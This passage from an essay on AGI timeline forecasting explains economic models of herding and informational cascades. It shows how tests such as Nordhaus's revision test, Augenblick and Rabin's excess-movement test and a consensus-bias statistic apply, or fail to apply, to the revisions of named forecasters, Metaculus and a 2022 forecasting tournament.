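McCandlish also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. That analysis could correct mistakes in METR's reasoning, but it would use the same models and scores. Forecasters would learn more from a similar investigation at OpenAI or Google, because it could show that progress there hadn't sped up.

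## How to tell herding from a shared response to evidence

When many forecasters arrive at the same date, as the AI Futures Project's members did in November 2026, they may have responded to the same evidence or copied each other. Economists face this problem with investors and professional forecasters, and have built models of copying and tests for it. The tests need more data than anyone has published on AGI forecasts, but some can be partly applied.

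### How copying goes wrong

Sensible people can reach the wrong answer by copying each other, even if none of them cares about fitting in. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described this as an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model that year.

Suppose that people decide one after another whether AGI is near, and that both answers are equally likely at the start. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. They can see what earlier people decided but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

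The first person bases her answer on her own evidence, so everyone can tell from the answer what her evidence was. If the second person's evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he flips a coin.

Now suppose the first two people both said "near". The third should say "near" too, even if her own evidence points the other way. The first answer favours "near" by 2 to 1, and the second by only 5 to 4, because the second person may have flipped a coin. Together they favour "near" by 2.5 to 1, which outweighs her own evidence of 2 to 1 against. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's answer, because she would have said "near" whatever her evidence was. He therefore faces the same choice she did, and so does everyone after him.

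| First two answers | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5/9 | Everyone after them is right |
| Both wrong | 2/9 | Everyone after them is wrong |
| One of each | 2/9 | The next two people start afresh |

The group settles on the wrong answer 29% of the time, while one person alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a group of any size does only slightly better. If 101 people had voted without seeing each other's answers, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. Half of the wrong cascades start from one misleading piece of evidence and a coin flip.

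A well-informed leader can make a group slightly less accurate. If the first person is right 70% of the time and everybody knows it, everyone after her should follow her regardless of their own evidence. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 71% when nobody is better informed than the others.

Unlike the people in this model, AGI forecasters can give numbers. Evidence disappears in the example because people say only "near" or "not near". If the first person had said "67%" and the second "50%", the third could have worked out what both of them had seen. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. Cascades are therefore a bigger danger when people talk about "short timelines" or choose a career than when they publish probabilities.

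Cascades are also fragile. A cascade reflects only the first few people's private evidence, so public news weaker than one person's private evidence can break it, however many people have joined. In one example, where private evidence was right three times in four, the thousandth person was in a correct cascade 81% of the time. Adding an average of one piece of public evidence per thousand people raised that to 86%, and adding ten raised it to 98%. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a cascade about what AI can currently do shouldn't stay wrong for long. A cascade about when AGI will arrive could stay wrong longer, because no release settles that question.

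### Copying to protect a reputation

People may also copy a forecast they privately doubt. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that a manager may imitate an earlier manager to improve his reputation for ability. Well-informed people tend to agree because they see the same facts, so agreeing with others makes someone look well informed. Being wrong is also less embarrassing when others made the same mistake.

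An information cascade stays easy to reverse as it grows, but conformity enforced by social penalties becomes harder to reverse as more people join. If the safety community had heavily penalized late AGI forecasts in 2025, its prominent members should have found it hard to move their forecasts later, but several did. This is some evidence against a strong penalty, though a famous forecaster can hold an unfashionable view more easily than a junior researcher can.

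### Can past revisions predict the next one?

A forecaster who uses all her information shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test. Let *p*ₜ be her probability at time *t* that AGI arrives by 2036, and let *r*ₜ = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ be her latest revision. Then estimate β in

*r*ₜ = β*r*ₜ₋₁ + error.

If the forecaster is efficient, β is zero. If β is positive, her revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and if it's negative, they tend to reverse. Nordhaus found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests of forecasts about the economy, energy use and oil prices.

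The test needs many forecasts of one event by the same person. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) recommends pooling several events when there are only a few forecasts of each.

Testing whether forecasts shift predictably in one direction doesn't work on median dates, because a rational forecaster can expect her median to move. Suppose she gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2060, and expects to learn next year which it will be. Her probability of AGI by 2036 is 40% now and will become either 100% or 0%, so on average she expects it to stay at 40%. Her median is 2060, with a 40% chance of falling to 2030 and no chance of rising, so on average she expects it to move twelve years earlier.

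Even probabilities of AGI by a fixed date can drift in one direction, because we see only the history in which AGI hasn't arrived. Someone who assumes a constant hazard rate of 5% a year gives AGI a 39% chance of arriving in the ten years before 2036. If a year passes without AGI, she lowers that to 36%, and after another such year to 33%. This drift is downward, so it can't explain the upward revisions that forecasters have made since 2020.

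Group forecasts are harder to interpret than individual ones. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) lists results from two studies of the same international survey of economists. For economic growth, β averaged 0.31 when researchers pooled the panel's forecasts and only 0.09 when they followed individual panellists, though the countries differed somewhat between the studies. A group's average forecast can drift in one direction just because its members hear the news at different times. If a different third of a group reads about PaLM each month, and each person updates fully right away, the average will move the same way for three months.

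A nonzero β also isn't enough to determine its cause. Franses and colleagues treat a forecast as a model's output plus the forecaster's intuition, and show that quite different reactions to current and past news can produce the same β.

### Does changing your mind leave you more certain?

A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning something. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how far her probability moves with how much more certain she becomes. Her movement is the sum of her squared revisions,

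*M* = Σ(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)².

Her uncertainty at any time is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50%. *R* is her uncertainty at the start minus her uncertainty at the end. For a rational forecaster, *M* and *R* have the same expected value.

If a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 10% to 50% in four equal steps, each revision is 0.1, so *M* = 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so *R* is −0.16. Her excess movement, *M* − *R*, is therefore 0.20, whereas a rational forecaster's averages zero.

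She may still be entirely rational. Suppose she thinks AGI will arrive by 2036 only if AI progress gets past four obstacles. She gives it a 1/2 chance of passing the first, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 for the next three, and a 1/2 chance of reaching AGI by 2036 if it passes them all. Each success raises her probability of AGI by ten points, and any failure drops it to zero. The chance of passing all four is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or one in five. Her excess is 0.20 in that case and averages −0.05 in the other four cases in five, so her expected excess is zero.

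We saw only one of her possible histories, so we can't tell whether she updates badly or got one of the less likely outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin's test requires movement above 1.64 to reject rational updating at the 5% level from one complete history that starts at 10%. Her movement is 0.04, and would reach only 0.29 if AGI arrived and took her from 50% to 100%. To exceed 1.64, she would have to swing between 10% and 50% eleven times.

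With many histories, the test statistic is

*Z* = √*n* × (average excess per revision) / *s*,

where *n* is the number of revisions and *s* is the standard deviation of their excesses. It needs total movement of at least 3, which would take 75 forecasters like this one. They would also have to be forecasting unrelated events, because 75 people who are all watching the same AI progress don't provide 75 independent histories.

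When researchers do have the data, the test can detect excessive updating. More than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events changed their forecasts about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. This doesn't show that they herded, because herding can cause too much movement, if people follow a crowd back and forth, or too little, if they cling to a fixed consensus.

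Median dates are unsuitable here too. Average dates are more suitable, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that we can't call any sequence of them irrational, however much the dates jump, unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was.

### What the AGI record allows

The four people with the best-documented histories each gave a probability for a fixed date and later revised it. (Lifland's earlier figure was a little over 10%, treated here as 10%.) The last column applies a limit on such revisions. A rational forecaster at 10% can have at most a 40% chance of later being at 25% or above, because a higher chance would mean her 10% was too low to begin with.

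| Forecaster and event | Revision | Movement | Rise in uncertainty | Excess | Greatest chance of such a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI by 2036 | 15% to 35% | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.14 | 43% |
| Irpan, AGI by 2035 | 10% to 25% | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.12 | 40% |
| Lifland, AGI by 2036 | 10% to 20% | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Kokotajlo, human parity by 2040 | 30% to 40% | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.04 | 75% |

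Total movement is about 0.08, so the *Z* test would need about 36 times as much. Nordhaus's test can't be used because it needs at least two revisions of the same probability.

All four revisions went up. If the forecasters had been studying four unrelated subjects, rational updating would have produced this at most 6% of the time. But they were all studying AI, so one run of good results could have moved everyone. Allowing for that raises the limit to 40% and removes most of the apparent evidence of bad updating.

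Metaculus provides a longer series. Interpolating between the published quartiles of the harder question gives a rough probability of AGI by the end of November 2031. This probability was 50% around December 2024 and higher in February 2025, because the median had moved to April 2030. It fell to about 42% by October 2025 and was about 54% a year later. At this spacing, each revision reversed the one before, whereas a self-feeding rush toward short timelines would push the probability up repeatedly. But three revisions by a changing set of people can't establish much, and more frequent readings would include some consecutive moves in the same direction. In 2022, for instance, the probability of weak AGI by 2036 rose between March and April and again by October, though the number of forecasters was also growing.

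### Underreaction looks similar

A forecaster working alone can produce steady revisions in one direction, which people often take as a sign of herding, by underreacting to evidence. Suppose a new result should move her from 10% to 50%, but she closes only half of the remaining gap each month. Her forecasts will be 30%, 40%, 45% and 47.5%. Each revision is half the size of the last, so β is 0.5 without any herding.

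Strong evidence seems especially likely to cause this. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters do the same, they will change their timelines too much after a routine model release and too little after something like the Mathematical Olympiad gold.

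A forecaster who underreacted to evidence would catch up with it on her own, whereas a herding forecaster moves when others move. With dated individual forecasts, an economist could regress each person's revision on her previous revision and on the gap between her forecast and the consensus she could see. The previous revision should predict the next one if people underreact, and the gap should predict it if they copy. The gap would also predict it if they were reasonably deferring to others.

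There are hints of both underreaction and copying in the record. Cotra said she had an incentive to update slowly, which would cause underreaction, while Lifland attributed the mid-2024 change in his timelines partly to the people he spent time with. At the group level, underreaction fits the sudden end of the fall in Metaculus timelines after GPT-4 no better than copying does.

### Leaning toward the consensus

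The economists Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati devised a test that can separate herding from sensible deference by comparing forecasts with what eventually happened.

Let *F* be someone's forecast, *C* the consensus she could see when she made it, and *A* the actual result. If *F* is her honest median, the result should be equally likely to land above or below it, whichever side of the consensus she is on. If she shades her forecast toward the consensus, results will tend to fall on the far side of it. When she is above the consensus, for example, her forecast will be too low more than half the time. The test statistic averages the two cases:

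*S* = ½[*P*(*F* > *A* | *F* > *C*) + *P*(*F* < *A* | *F* < *C*)].

An *S* of one half means no bias, a lower value means herding, and a higher value means forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Suppose that 40 of 100 forecasts above the consensus overshoot the result, and 42 of 100 below it undershoot. Then *S* is 0.41, which is about two and a half standard errors below one half if the forecasts are independent.

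A forecaster who gives the consensus the weight it deserves still reports her honest median, so *S* stays at one half. *S* falls below one half only when forecasters give the consensus too much weight.

But the test needs known outcomes, so it can't be applied to AGI dates until AGI arrives. Benchmark forecasts are the obvious substitute, but a big enough surprise makes the test useless for them too. If every forecaster underestimates a score, none of the forecasts above the consensus is too high and all of those below it are too low, so *S* is exactly one half whether or not the forecasters herded. This could be a serious problem for the 2022 tournament's language-model questions, on which AI systems did much better than most people expected. A good test would use many questions, including some where progress was slower than people expected.

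It would also not show whether the same people herd about AGI, because benchmark questions resolve within a few years and few people build a reputation or choose a career around a score on MATH.

### Falling disagreement

If forecasts move closer together when nothing new has happened, people may be copying each other. A simple measure of this is the standard deviation of the later forecasts divided by that of the earlier ones. The ratio should stay near one if forecasters have no new information and no contact with each other.

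The measure requires the same people on both dates and little new evidence between them. The result can also depend on the units. If one forecaster's median wait falls from 40 years to 20 and another's from 10 to 5, the gap between them shrinks from 30 years to 15, even though both have only halved their estimates.

The 2022 tournament recorded how its participants' disagreement changed over four months. Participants forecast the date of an advanced AI system, defined by tests much like those in the harder Metaculus question but without the model car. According to Hadshar, the standard deviation of their median dates fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI specialists. Participants also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and disagreement about that date fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among specialists.

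The superforecasters' convergence is compatible with herding, but the tournament encouraged convergence by having them work in teams and by scoring distant questions in a way that rewarded moving toward the likely group answer. Teammates also had older evidence to share. A superforecaster who first heard about PaLM from a teammate in August was getting new information, even though PaLM had been public since April.

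The specialists' figure is much weaker evidence because only nine of them gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the Bostrom question. If nine dates were spaced five years apart from 2026 to 2066, changing the last one to 2087 would raise the standard deviation by 35%.

The superforecasters' median was 2060, compared with 2046 for the specialists and 2040 for the harder Metaculus question, so if they herded, they herded toward late dates. The tournament therefore doesn't support the idea that discussing AGI in a group inevitably shortens people's timelines. To separate learning from conformity, the organisers could have asked everyone the same question again some months later, in private and with no reward for matching others. People who had learned something should have kept their new dates, while those who had only conformed might have drifted back.

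### Signs in the record

Without enough data for formal tests, one has to look for behaviour that copying explains better than evidence does.

Reversals are especially useful because they are rarer than moves toward earlier dates, which almost everyone's forecasts made over the long run. Kokotajlo is the obvious person to check as a possible leader. In 2025, the median on the harder Metaculus question moved to a later date, as his did. But he turned back toward earlier dates in spring 2026, while the Metaculus median hardly moved until after July. By then, his group's dates had almost stopped moving. Metaculus forecasters could have been following him with a delay of several months, but more likely most of them weren't following him.

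Forecasters can adopt each other's reasons as well as their dates. Hadshar reports that the tournament's teams gave other people's opinions among their reasons for expecting AI sooner. They noted that other forecasts had recently moved earlier and that people who had thought a lot about timelines tended to have shorter ones, and they cited Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecasts. It was good practice to be open about this, but a later reader could still mistake the tournament for independent support for Cotra.

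Sharing a model creates the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model but kept her estimates of how much computation training would require. This gave about a 20% chance that the computation for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050, compared with her 46%. If the two figures had matched, they would have looked like independent confirmation, even though both relied on her model and her estimates of training computation.

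Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying or a common source than shared reasons are, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. For example, four newspapers presented Lifland's model settings as Kokotajlo's view. They are unlikely to have made that mistake independently, but they may have copied each other or used the same website.

| Sign that favours herding | What a shared response to evidence would look like | What would weaken the sign |
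|---|---|---|
| Forecasts move after a prominent person's statement, with no new evidence nearby | People who never saw the statement move at about the same time | The statement contained a new argument or private evidence |
| People give the same reasons in the same words, or repeat the same mistake | People cite different evidence and make different mistakes | One piece of evidence was so striking that everyone would mention it |
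| People count several forecasts from one model as independent | Forecasts from unrelated methods and data also agree | Each forecaster tested the model against data of their own |
| Followers reverse when the leader reverses | People reverse only if the leader's reason applies to their own forecast | New evidence gave the leader and the followers the same reason to reverse |
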